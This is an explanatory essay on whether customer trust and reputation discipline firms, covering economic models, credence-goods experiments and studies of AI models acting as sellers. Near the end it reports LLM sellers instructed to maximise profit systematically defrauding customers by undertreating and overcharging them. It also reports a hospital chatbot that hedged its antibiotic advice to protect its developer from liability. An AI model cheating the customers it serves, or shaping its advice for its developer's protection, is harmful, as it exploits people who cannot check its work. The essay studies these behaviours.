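# Does Customer Trust Keep Companies That Deploy AI Honest?

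## How can customers' trust discipline a firm?

Market discipline is the pressure on a firm to behave well because it would otherwise lose business. A restaurant that serves bad fish loses its regulars, so an owner who fears losing them buys fresh fish. Economists have worked out in some detail when this pressure is strong enough to keep a seller honest. Companies that sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) appeal to market discipline when they say that losing their customers' trust would cost them more than cheating could earn. If they are right, the public can leave much of their conduct to the market. But they may be right about some kinds of conduct and wrong about others.

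A *developer* is a company that builds an AI model. A *deployer* is a company that uses an AI system in its dealings with people, whether or not it built the model. A *customer* is whoever pays the firm and can take their business elsewhere. A *third party* is someone harmed by a firm they do not trade with. If a developer sells access to its model to a software company, which uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants and sells the tool to employers, then the software company is the developer's customer and the employers are the software company's customers. An applicant whom the tool ranks unfairly is a third party. She can complain or sue, but she cannot punish any of these firms by leaving, because she buys nothing from them.

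### Why a trusted seller might stay honest

The strong form of this claim goes back at least to Adam Smith. In his lectures on jurisprudence, he said that a person who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day cannot gain as much by cheating his neighbours as "the very appearance of a cheat would make him lose". The economist Milton Friedman said on American television in 1980 that consumers do not need rules and regulation because the market itself protects them. The legal scholar Arbel (2019) cites both remarks in *Reputation Failure* and then disputes them.

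The economists Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much a firm has to lose by cheating. To see how far repeat business alone could hold a seller to a promise, they assumed that no court enforces the contract and that managers care only about wealth. In their model, buyers cannot tell good quality from bad before they buy, but they find out afterwards and tell one another at no cost. A firm that cheats one buyer in this period therefore loses every buyer in the next.

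The threat of losing customers is not enough to keep a firm honest. Suppose competition has pushed the price down to the average cost of making the good version of a product. An honest firm then earns nothing above its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. A firm that secretly makes the cheap version and charges the price of the good one keeps the difference for one period, then moves its staff and equipment into another trade. Buyers who understand this refuse to pay for the good version, so nobody makes it.

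A price above cost can keep a firm honest. If honest firms earn extra on every sale, a firm that cheats loses those future earnings, and if the extra is large enough, they are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this extra to "protection money" that buyers pay for performance. They show that a high enough price exists under fairly general cost conditions. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, it exists unless a cheating firm would raise its output by more than twenty times what an honest firm produces. Smith similarly thought goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious metals.

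High margins attract new firms, which cannot compete by cutting prices because buyers would read a low price as a sign of low quality. Instead, they compete by spending on things that lose their value if the firm loses its good reputation, such as a logo, an expensive sign, or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Klein and Leffler liken this spending to collateral. On their account, a celebrity who endorses a product need not use it, because the endorsement is meant to show that the firm has spent money it can recover only through years of sales.

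In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Shapiro (1980) finds that the premium must equal the interest rate over one purchase period multiplied by the cost the firm would save by cheating. If a product costs $100 to make well and $60 to make at the lowest quality the law allows, and interest between purchases is 5 percent, the premium is 5 percent of $40, or $2. At a price of $102, a firm that cheats makes $42 once. An honest firm makes $2 now and $2 in every later period, which is also worth $42 today. Buyers therefore pay 2 percent above the cost of the product for their guarantee, which is about the most favourable result for the market that this argument can give.

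By the same formula, if people buy the product only once in ten years, interest over the gap comes to about 65 percent and the premium rises to about $26. If a minimum quality standard raises the cost of the worst legal version from $60 to $80, a firm that cheats saves only $20 and the premium falls by half. Shapiro (1983), who published this argument in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also stresses that the premium repays an investment. A new firm has no reputation, so it must sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn their quality. High margins on a trusted brand therefore don't prove that the firm has a monopoly.

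### What buyers can find out

The argument so far assumes that buyers learn a product's quality by using it, which is true of only some qualities. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson restates a distinction he drew in 1970 between *search* and *experience* qualities. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, before they pay, but they have to try a product to judge its experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. He writes that buyers' main control over experience qualities is whether they buy again, and Klein and Leffler's argument depends on that control.

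Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence* goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can tell afterwards whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. A driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed a new part or a turn of a screwdriver. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, mention the common advice to ask the mechanic for the old part, which at least shows that he replaced something. They also describe a stranger in a city who cannot tell whether the taxi driver has taken the shortest route.

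A customer who is satisfied with a credence good, such as a car repair, may have been cheated without knowing it. When he returns to the garage and recommends it to his friends, he rewards the conduct that market discipline should punish. Theory gives mixed predictions about how much reputation helps in such markets, and economists have run experiments to find out.

Most products combine all three kinds of quality. The monthly price of an AI chatbot and the list of languages it handles are search qualities. Its speed and manner are experience qualities, which a user can judge in an afternoon. For most users, it may be a credence quality whether the chatbot answered a question about a tax rule correctly, or whether it recommended a product because somebody paid for the placement. A company can therefore face strong pressure from customers over speed and almost none over paid placement.

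### From a harm to a lost customer

Between a harm and a loss to the firm that caused it, five things have to happen.

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone traces it to the firm.
3. Other customers hear about it.
4. Customers have somewhere else to go.
5. Enough of them leave.

Customers have the most trouble noticing problems with credence qualities, but they also miss harms to people outside the transaction because they are not looking for them. They cannot trace a problem to its source when they cannot tell which firm made what they bought. Klein and Leffler point out that the loss from a bad product then falls on every firm in the industry, so no single firm has much reason to avoid it. Something similar can happen when a deployer builds a service on another company's model and does not tell its customers whose model it is. The customers blame the deployer, if they blame anyone, and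 the developer's reputation does not suffer.

Customers have to learn of the harm, and Klein and Leffler assume that they do. They also assume a market full of identical honest rivals, so that a disappointed buyer loses nothing by switching. Real customers may have years of records stored with one provider or a contract with months to run, or they may find that every rival does the same thing. Even customers who know of the harm may stay. A person who learns that her bank has overcharged her by three dollars a year will probably not spend a Saturday moving her accounts. If the firm harms a third party, customers have to act out of sympathy or principle.

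### When honesty pays

These steps fit into a short formula. A trusted firm earns a margin *m*, its revenue minus its costs, in each period. Cheating adds a gain *c* in each period it continues. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of a dollar that arrives next period, so at *δ* = 0.9 that dollar is worth 90 cents. In each period of cheating, customers find out with probability *p*. If they do, the firm stops cheating and permanently loses a share *s* of its margin. The probability *p* depends on whether customers notice the cheating, trace it to the firm and hear about it, and *s* depends on whether they have somewhere else to go and actually leave.

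Consider a firm that is deciding whether to cheat for one period. It gains *c* now. If customers find out, it loses *s·m* in every period from the next one on, and that loss is worth *δ·s·m*/(1 − *δ*) today. The loss comes about with probability *p*, so the firm expects to lose *p* times that amount. Until exposure, it faces the same choice in every later period, so a firm that does not gain by cheating once does not gain by cheating for longer either. Honesty pays if

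*c* ≤ *δ·p·s·m* / (1 − *δ*).

With *δ* = 0.9, *p* = 1 and *s* = 1, the right-hand side is 9*m*, so a firm that would certainly lose all its customers in the next period turns down any gain smaller than nine periods of honest profit. Smith, Friedman and the companies that say trust is their most valuable asset have something like this case in mind. But the same firm, with the same product and equally moral managers, could face customers who find out with a probability of only 0.1 a period and cost it a fifth of its margin when they do. The right-hand side is then 0.18*m*, and cheating pays once it adds more than 18 percent to the margin.

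Shapiro derives the same relation differently. He finds that when customers detect a product's true quality only some of the time, the premium must rise in inverse proportion to the chance that they detect it. If they detect it one time in ten, an honest seller needs ten times the premium. He gives a safety feature as an example of an attribute that buyers find hard to detect even after purchase.

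Some harms are certain to come out, but late. Suppose that a policy stays hidden for *T* periods and then becomes public. The firm collects *c* in each of the *T* periods, which is worth *c*(1 − *δ*^*T*)/(1 − *δ*) today. From then on it loses *s·m* a period, which is worth *δ*^*T*·*s·m*/(1 − *δ*) today. Setting the gain against the loss, honesty pays if

*c* ≤ *s·m·δ*^*T* / (1 − *δ*^*T*).

For *T* = 1 and *s* = 1 this gives 9*m* again. For *T* = 10 it gives about 0.535*m*, because the firm collects its gain ten times and the punishment comes so late that it counts for about a third of its face value. Shapiro also derives this case, for customers who observe quality only after a lag. His premium grows with compound interest over the length of the lag.

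The table sets out what each defect in market discipline does, alone and in combination, with *δ* = 0.9 throughout.

| Harm | When customers find out | Share of margin lost | Largest gain per period at which honesty still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to everyone | next period, for certain | all | 9*m* |
| Diffuse | next period, for certain | one fifth | 1.8*m* |
| Mostly invisible | 1 chance in 10 each period | all | 0.9*m* |
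| Delayed | after 10 periods, for certain | all | 0.535*m* |
| Mostly invisible and diffuse | 1 chance in 10 each period | one fifth | 0.18*m* |
| Delayed and diffuse | after 10 periods, for certain | one fifth | 0.107*m* |

If nobody will ever see a harm, *p* is zero, and so is the right-hand side. No margin is then large enough to protect the customer. A firm that earns billions from its reputation has no more reason to avoid such a harm than a firm that earns nothing from its reputation.

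A fixed delay before exposure weakens discipline more than an uncertain date with the same average wait. If the chance of exposure is one in ten each period, the average wait is ten periods and the threshold is 0.9*m*, compared with 0.535*m* when exposure comes after exactly ten. The threshold is higher with an uncertain date because the firm might be caught early, when it has gained little and still has most to lose.

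Spreading a harm over many people changes *p* and *s* in opposite directions. If each of a thousand customers has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting an overcharge in a given period, the chance that at least one of them spots it is about 63 percent. With ten thousand customers it is close to certain. So a small harm to many people can be easier to discover than a large harm to one. But one customer spotting the overcharge does not by itself expose it, and if each customer has lost only a few dollars, few of them leave. Even if the overcharge makes the news, the firm may lose little or no business.

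Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, moderate weaknesses at each step can lower the threshold sharply. Suppose that noticing, tracing and hearing each happen with a probability of one half, that half of the customers have an alternative, and that half of those leave. Then *p* is one eighth and *s* is one quarter, and the threshold drops from 9*m* to about 0.28*m*.

Competition also has a mixed effect. It gives customers somewhere else to go, which raises *s*, but it cuts prices, which lowers *m*. A monopolist has a high margin but its customers can't leave, while a firm in a price war could easily lose its customers but makes no profit on them. Trust disciplines a firm most when buyers have a choice and are willing to pay extra for a trusted name.

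### What the formulas assume

The assumptions that lost customers never return and that the firm stops cheating when customers find out make honesty look easier than it may be. If customers forgive after three periods, the best case falls from 9*m* to about 2.4*m*, and the case with *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2 falls from 0.18*m* to about 0.05*m*. If lost customers never return but the firm keeps cheating those who stay, 0.18*m* falls to roughly 0.10*m*. Researchers have studied how much business firms actually lose, and for how long, mainly through share prices after scandals.

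The firm's horizon matters as much as its customers' memory. If the discount factor *δ* is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the best case is worth one period's margin instead of nine. Managers who expect to leave, or owners who expect the firm to fail, discount the future about this heavily. Klein and Leffler show that if the firm has a known final period, the premium can't deter cheating in any period. Nothing deters cheating in the last period, so buyers pay only for minimum quality then. The firm therefore has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If buyers know that the firm will close some day but not when, the premium can still work.

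Growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler note that firms expecting demand to rise need a smaller premium, because their future business is larger than their present business. If the margin grows by 5 percent a period and exposure is certain and immediate, the threshold rises from 9*m* to about 17*m*. This is one of the better arguments for trusting a young company in an expanding market, including an AI developer, provided it expects to survive and its customers would leave if they caught it cheating.

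The formulas also treat *c* as fixed, but a cheating firm may be able to serve many more customers before anyone finds out. Klein and Leffler expect little reliance on brand names where a dishonest firm can expand a great deal at little extra cost. Their example is money, which governments usually supply because a private issuer could print any amount. Software is somewhat similar because copies cost almost nothing, although each answer from a large AI model still uses computing power.

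Even without other complications, reputation takes time to reward good conduct. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) found that this delay can make reputation an imperfect check on sellers. He showed that when sellers choose their quality once and for all and buyers' expectations prove correct, quality is lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

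### Who tells the other customers?

The probability *p* depends on people taking the trouble to speak. Arbel objects that someone has to produce a reputation, whereas economists who write about reputation tend to treat it as something that simply emerges once enough people have bought a product. He describes a customer who wrote a 143-word review of a cleaning service and attached six photographs of her home. A reviewer spends time and occasionally risks a lawsuit from the seller, while strangers get the benefit. Reviews are therefore what economists call a public good, and people write too few of them.

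Arbel expects reputational information to be distorted in three ways. It comes slowly. It overrepresents extreme experiences, because people write when they are delighted or angry but not when they are mildly disappointed. Some of it is also insincere, because people are influenced by how they will look, what others have already said, or a payment. When eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other after every sale, buyers left artificially good ratings in the hope of getting good ones back, and some feared retaliation if they left a bad one.

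Arbel's evidence from review sites supports the same conclusion. Across millions of products on Amazon, ratings cluster at the extremes, with fewer in the middle. When researchers asked people in a laboratory to rate products, the ratings were distributed very differently. This suggests that much of the distortion comes from people choosing whether to write a review, rather than from differences in the products themselves. Arbel also cites a comparison of online ratings with test scores in the magazine *Consumer Reports*, in which the average correlation was 0.18 and about a third of the correlations were negative. This is harder to interpret, because professional testers and ordinary buyers may care about different things, and a weak correlation does not show which of them is mistaken.

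Each distortion has a place in the formulas. Slow reviews lengthen *T*. A bias toward extremes lowers *p* for exactly those harms that are small and widely spread, since a customer who has lost three dollars has a dull story to tell. Insincere reviews bring in something new, which is blame for firms that did nothing wrong. Suppose that an honest firm runs a chance *f* in each period of losing its good name through false reports. The condition for honesty becomes

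*c* ≤ *δ*(*p* − *f*)*s·m* / (1 − *δ* + *δf*).

Honest conduct now protects the firm's reputation only to the extent that *p* exceeds *f*, and that reputation is worth less because the firm may lose it even if it is honest. With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the threshold falls from 4.5*m* when false reports never stick to about 1.9*m* when they stick one time in ten.

Arbel used a computer simulation to test how well sophisticated consumers could correct for these problems. Their methods helped only up to a point, because a biased and noisy sample contains limited information. He does not think that every reputation system fails badly, but he argues that dishonest sellers can survive where these systems fall short, sometimes for a long time, and that lawmakers should be wary of relying on reviews to replace consumer protection.

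Defenders of market discipline can answer that reviews are only one channel and that firms themselves build others. Klein and Leffler observe that a franchise chain lets people pool their experience of separate sellers, so a traveller who has never visited a town knows what to expect from the branch there. A company with many products puts all of them at risk when one disappoints, if buyers respond by dropping the whole range. A large firm also has more customers who know one another. Each of these arrangements raises *p* or the amount at stake, so a firm that wants buyers' trust has reason to choose them.

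Professional reviewers get round the public-good problem in another way, as Arbel acknowledges. They sell their findings, which copyright protects, so they can afford to test things that no single buyer would. The press can also make one customer's private complaint widely known, as it did in 2009 when newspapers wrote about "United Breaks Guitars", a song the musician Dave Carroll had put on YouTube. Arbel repeats the estimate that the airline's share price fell by ten cents and its market value by $180 million. A ten-cent fall can have many causes, so the figure is weak evidence of what the song cost the airline.

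How far these channels help depends on whether customers can learn from one another's experience. The legal scholars Richard Epstein and Oren Bar-Gill disagreed about this in a debate over consumer contracts that Arbel recounts. Epstein thought that reputation corrects most mistakes about standardised products. Bar-Gill replied that many products are not standardised, and that what one buyer learns may be of no use to someone who bought a different version. A magazine can test one washing machine and judge the whole model, but it cannot do the same for an AI system that sets a separate price for each shopper or gives each user a different answer. A reviewer may get a fair price while another customer does not. To find the pattern, somebody has to compare many customers' records, which often only the firm has.

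## Does reputation stop experts from cheating customers who cannot judge the service?

A mechanic can cheat a customer who knows nothing about cars in three ways, which economists call *overtreatment*, *undertreatment* and *overcharging*. He can replace the whole cooler when a new gasket would have stopped the leak (overtreatment). He can fit a gasket when the cooler itself is broken, so that it leaks again within days (undertreatment). Or he can fit a gasket and bill for a cooler (overcharging). The customer can notice only undertreatment, because the car fails again, so the threat of losing customers should deter undertreatment somewhat and the other two very little.

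### Prices that remove the reason to cheat

Dulleck and Kerschbamer modelled a market without repeat business and found that an expert's own prices can make honesty his most profitable policy under three conditions. Customers must all have the same chance of a serious problem and value a repair equally. After a diagnosis, a customer must go through with the repair because starting again elsewhere would cost too much. Finally, either the customer must be able to check which service he received (*verifiability*), or the expert must have to provide a service good enough to solve the problem (*liability*).

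Figures from a later laboratory experiment in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrate the reasoning. A car is equally likely to have a small fault or a serious one. The cheap repair costs the mechanic 2 and fixes only the small fault, while the expensive repair costs 6 and fixes either. A working car is worth 10 to the customer. If the customer and mechanic do not trade, each gets 1.6.

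With neither verifiability nor liability, the mechanic earns most by always doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. The car works half the time, so the customer expects to gain 5 minus the price and will pay at most 3 in whole numbers. At that price the mechanic makes 1, less than the 1.6 he gets by staying out. They therefore don't trade, although an honest repair would have given them an average of 6 to share.

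If customers can verify which repair was done, the mechanic cannot bill for work he did not do, and they can work out from his prices which repair he will be tempted to do. For example, the cheap repair might cost him 2 and the expensive one 6. If he charges 6 and 8, he makes 4 on the cheap repair and 2 on the expensive one, so he does the cheap repair whatever is wrong with the car. If he charges 4 and 10, he always does the expensive one. If he charges 6 and 10, he makes 4 either way and has no reason to lie. Customers will pay more to a mechanic with equal margins, so one who cares only about money sets his prices that way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think this may be why many garages set standard times for each job and charge a uniform hourly rate.

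Liability leads to a flat price instead. The mechanic must get the car running, but the customer cannot see which repair he did, so the mechanic always bills for the expensive one. Customers expect this and look only at the higher price. In effect they pay one price for a working car, whatever was wrong with it. The mechanic keeps anything he saves, so he does no more work than the car needs.

The market fails in a different way depending on which condition is missing. Without liability or verifiability, experts undertreat everyone, and customers who do not value the repair highly enough leave. If customers can easily walk away after a diagnosis, the flat price breaks down because it makes people with small faults subsidise people with serious ones. A rival who offers only cheap repairs attracts the customers with small faults, while those with serious faults have to go to another expert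 and pay for a second diagnosis. If customers differ in how likely they are to have a serious fault, an expert with market power can profit by diagnosing the low-risk ones honestly and selling everyone else the expensive service without a real diagnosis.

The verifiability result also requires customers to know what each repair costs the mechanic, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. They also simply assume that an expert who earns the same from either repair will choose the right one.

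### An experiment with 936 participants

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model on 936 students. They switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on or off in every combination, which made 16 versions of the market. Groups of four sellers and four customers played for 16 periods. In each period, sellers posted a price for each service and customers decided whether to trade. The seller then learned the customer's problem, chose a service and sent a bill. Participants earned 14 euros on average.

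In the basic market, the computer paired customers with sellers at random, and customers could not recognise sellers they had met before. With reputation, customers could recognise sellers and recall their own dealings with them, but not other customers' dealings. With competition, each customer saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller.

The theory predicted that liability or verifiability alone would secure all the possible gains from trade. It predicted no gains from reputation alone because everyone knew that period 16 was the last, and Klein and Leffler showed that a known final period removes the deterrent to cheating from the start.

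The table shows the main results. Undertreatment is the share of customers with a serious problem who got the cheap service, and overcharging is the share of customers with a small problem who paid the higher price for the cheap service. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Version of the market | Customers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
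|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | ruled out | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | ruled out | 75% | 84% |

Liability raised efficiency by 66 percentage points, while reputation raised it by 9, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Reputation brought more customers into the market and reduced overcharging, but it did not reduce undertreatment, the form of cheating that customers could detect. Sellers gained from the extra trade, with their average profit rising from 2.69 to 3.21 a period. Customers earned 0.75, less than half of what they would have made by staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may make customers too trusting.

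Verifiability had almost no effect, although the theory ranked it equal to liability. Sellers posted equal margins only about 4 percent of the time, and when they did, they often overtreated. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to sellers' feelings about fairness. At prices of 4 and 8, an honest seller makes 2 whichever service he provides and the customer makes much more, so a seller who resents the gap can do the expensive repair on a small fault and leave the customer 4 worse off without earning any less himself. Sellers also had better motives than the theory assumed. In the market with no safeguards, more than a quarter of them treated every customer properly in all 16 periods, although they had no financial reason to do so.

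Customers in markets with liability paid about 10 percent more than in the market without safeguards, but they still earned twice as much. Adding reputation to these markets made no significant difference to trade, efficiency or overcharging.

The experiment's design favoured liability over reputation in two ways. First, the experimenters enforced liability perfectly by making undertreatment impossible. Real courts cannot do that, and Dulleck and colleagues note that a patient would struggle to prove that a pain is still there. Second, the experiment tested a weak form of reputation, based on one customer's memory of a few dealings.

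Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran on experience goods, where reputation had large effects. In those experiments, every buyer needed high quality, so cheated buyers always knew it. In Dulleck and colleagues' credence goods market, half the customers had a small problem that the cheap service would fix, and they learned nothing about what the seller would have done with a serious one. The contrast suggests that detection matters a great deal. But Huck and his colleagues also found that buyers fared no better when they could see a seller's dealings with everyone than when they knew only their own, so it is uncertain how much a public record would have helped.

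Price competition can make reputation less effective at preventing fraud. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, let sellers build a reputation and compared markets with fixed prices to those where sellers set their own. They found significantly more fraud when sellers competed on price, because falling prices discouraged them from competing on quality. This fits the argument that reputation protects customers only if it earns sellers a profit margin worth keeping.

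### Garages, taxis and dentists

Researchers often study fraud outside the laboratory by sending in customers who already know what service they need. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews several such studies. In Switzerland, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them (28 percent) recommended treatment. Dentists did this more often when the patient appeared to be of low social and economic status. In Athens, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and two colleagues had undercover passengers take taxis. About 45 percent of the drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 percent charged more than the fare for the distance they drove. Drivers in a large city rarely meet the same passenger twice, so the prospect of repeat business gives them little reason to be honest.

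Garages have regular customers, so the economist Henry Schneider used them to test the effect of reputation directly in a study published in 2012. Undercover researchers took a test car to garages, posing as either one-time customers or people who would bring repeat business. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, more than half of the garages' repairs were unnecessary. Garages also often missed faults that needed attention. They did not treat potential repeat customers significantly better than one-time customers.

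A small benefit is still possible, but this result is what one would expect if the mechanic thinks neither customer can judge his work. A customer who will need ten more repairs is worth more to a garage than one who is passing through, even if the garage cheats her, provided she never finds out.

Some evidence from garages suggests that reputation discourages overcharging. Rasch and Waibel used data from the German Automobile Association, which regularly checks garages across the country, and found that garages with little concern for their reputation had more reason to overcharge. So did garages in financial trouble, as one would expect, since they may not survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation. Overcharging was lower where competition was more intense, the opposite of what Mimra and colleagues found in the laboratory. The German findings are correlations, so other differences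 between the garages may explain them.

Customers could use the internet to find out what is wrong with their property or which repairers to trust. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested both uses in a field experiment on repairs. According to Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, self-diagnosis did not improve outcomes, but online ratings did. This is perhaps the best field evidence here for reputation. The ratings were a public record, which customers in the 2011 experiment did not have. Ratings can be useful even if reviewers don't know whether their repairs were necessary, because they know what they paid.

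Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter studied computer repair shops in Austria, telling some of them that an insurer would cover the bill. They found fraud, mostly charges for hours that nobody had worked. A customer with insurance has little reason to check the charges or choose a cheaper shop next time, so the shop risks less by padding the bill.

### When a good name makes advice worse

In the studies discussed so far, reputation at worst had no effect, but an expert who wants to look honest may give worse advice than one who doesn't care how he looks. *Bad Reputation* (2003), by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, shows how this could happen in a model that is also about a mechanic. In the model, half of all cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, and a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Customers can see which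 repairs a mechanic has done in the past, but not which repairs the cars needed.

Suppose that the right repair is worth $100 to a customer, that the wrong one leaves her $200 worse off, and that one mechanic in ten is dishonest. An honest mechanic does the right repair, which means replacing half of the engines he sees, while a dishonest one replaces all of them. The customer gains $100 from an honest mechanic and loses $50 on average from a dishonest one, so she should go as long as the chance that he is dishonest is below two thirds. Each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. After four in a row, which can happen to an honest mechanic by chance, the probability has risen from 10 percent to 64 percent. A fifth would raise it to 78 percent, and customers would stop coming.

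If the next car also needs an engine, the honest mechanic has a strong reason to do a tune-up instead. He harms one customer, but he proves that he is not the kind of mechanic who always replaces engines. Customers can foresee this, and a mechanic who will do a tune-up whatever is wrong is no use to them, so they already stay away at 64 percent. That means the fourth engine would end his business, so he has the same reason to avoid replacing it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier engine, back to the first car. If the mechanic cares enough about his future, nobody hires him, although he would have kept his customers if he had cared only about the current car.

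The collapse depends on customers who come once and know only the list of past repairs. Ely and Välimäki found that such losses can be avoided when customers, like the mechanic, have long-run interests. The market would probably not unravel completely if some customers came regardless of the mechanic's record. But even without a complete collapse, experts can be tempted to avoid the right service because it looks bad. A surgeon known for operating often, for example, might hesitate to operate on a patient who needs surgery.

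Customers can also reward the wrong thing. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) examines vehicle emissions inspections in California. Drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, and stations that failed more cars overall attracted less business. The loss of repeat business protects drivers by discouraging inspectors who also sell repairs from failing sound cars. But drivers would also like their dirty cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust cannot take their business elsewhere. Hubbard's figures show that the pressure to pass cars is strong, but they do not by themselves show how many cars passed that should have failed.

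Developers' efforts to protect themselves may affect a chatbot's advice in a similar way. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They gave a random half of some doctors' patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a developer could be sued over a bad drug recommendation, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective.

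Although only 17 percent of the patients with access used the chatbot, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points across the whole group, from 87 percent, and the share that included tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. It is unclear whether patients were worse off, because doctors in China are known to overprescribe some of these drugs, and the patients with access were, if anything, slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. The experiment does not separate the developer's wish to avoid blame from ordinary medical caution. It does show that a developer's choices about what its model will say can change what doctors do, in a market where few patients could tell whether a test was needed.

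### When the expert is an AI model

Economists have begun to rerun the 2011 experiment with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Erlei kept the costs and values but had participants deal with each other only once, so reputation could not affect their behaviour. Human customers chose among four sellers, who were either people or copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each copy was instructed to maximise its earnings, which went to the human it acted for.

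Without liability or verifiability, 66 percent of customers approached a human seller, but only 44 to 50 percent approached an LLM. They were right to be cautious, because the LLM always provided the cheap service and charged the higher price, while about 70 percent of the human sellers did not plan to defraud anyone. With liability, the gap disappeared, and 77 or 78 percent of customers approached each kind of seller. In most versions of the market, sellers with LLMs earned more than human sellers, at the customers' expense, so a business might want to adopt such a system even if customers trusted it less.

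Erlei then let human sellers decide whether to hand over their prices and treatment decisions to the LLM, and in one version let them choose its instructions. Most sellers used it. Many told it to pursue their own profit, but about as many told it to maximise the total earnings of seller and customer. Letting sellers choose the instructions did not help customers who could not see them. When customers could see them and no other safeguard applied, the share of customers who picked a profit-maximising LLM fell from 53 to 11 percent, while the share who picked one instructed to maximise joint earnings rose from 20 to 58 percent. Efficiency rose from 52 to 74 percent.

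Disclosure let customers check the LLM's instructions before they bought, instead of taking them on trust. But they could rely on what they saw only because the experimenter guaranteed that the instructions were real. If a company published its model's instructions, customers would have no such guarantee, and few could test whether the model follows them. The sellers in the experiment also did not know that customers would see their choice. If they had known, some might have chosen generous instructions to attract customers, which would have done customers no harm as long as the LLM obeyed.

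Erlei and Meub (2026) reintroduced reputation in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers in markets that lasted either one round or 16. In single-round markets without liability or verifiability, customers traded only when sellers were instructed to maximise joint earnings. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all customers traded, but sellers not instructed to consider the customer still cheated almost every time.

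When sellers had no stated objective, customers who could recognise them earned $184 in total over the 16 rounds, compared with $103 for those who could not. When sellers were instructed to maximise their own profit, customers who could recognise them earned only $55, compared with $160 for those who could not and about $102 if they had stayed out of the market. Erlei and Meub explain that customers chose sellers mainly for their low prices. They kept going back to sellers who had cheated them, so the sellers had nothing to fear from being recognised.

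Where reputation did change sellers' behaviour, it often reduced undertreatment slightly and increased overtreatment. The 2011 experiment may show the same pattern. In its market with verifiability, undertreatment was 38 percent when customers could recognise their sellers and 60 percent when they could not, though this difference was not statistically significant. Recognition also raised overtreatment significantly, from 5 to 12 percent. A seller whom customers can identify has reason to avoid a visible failure, and providing too much is a safe way to do that.

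The sellers' instructions mattered far more than reputation did. GPT-5.1 sellers told to be fair, or to maximise joint earnings, rarely undertreated anyone, and markets with such sellers achieved over 80 percent of the possible gains on average. But these results come from simulated games played by AI models, and they depend on the model. Erlei tried several other models before settling on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found they could not follow the rules reliably. A customer's AI agent that kept careful records and dropped dishonest sellers might make reputation work much better than it did in these simulations.

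### From the laboratory to the large firm

Most of the differences between a student in a laboratory and a bank or software company make reputation a stronger restraint on the company. The company expects to trade for decades, with no known end date. It has millions of customers, some of whom write reviews or talk to journalists, and it has far more to lose than a few euros. The 2011 experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a large firm will treat customers who can eventually see what it did to them.

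When no customer can tell whether a service was necessary, a company's good reputation shows only that it does not undertreat. Customers of a chain of garages know that their cars run after a repair, but not whether they needed the repair. Reputation may even reward overtreatment, since a garage that replaces every worn part will have fewer cars come back.

Comparing many cases can reveal patterns that no customer could see from a single case. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study of seven major surgical operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have had one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. But this figure is not broken down by hospital, so patients cannot use it to choose a better one.

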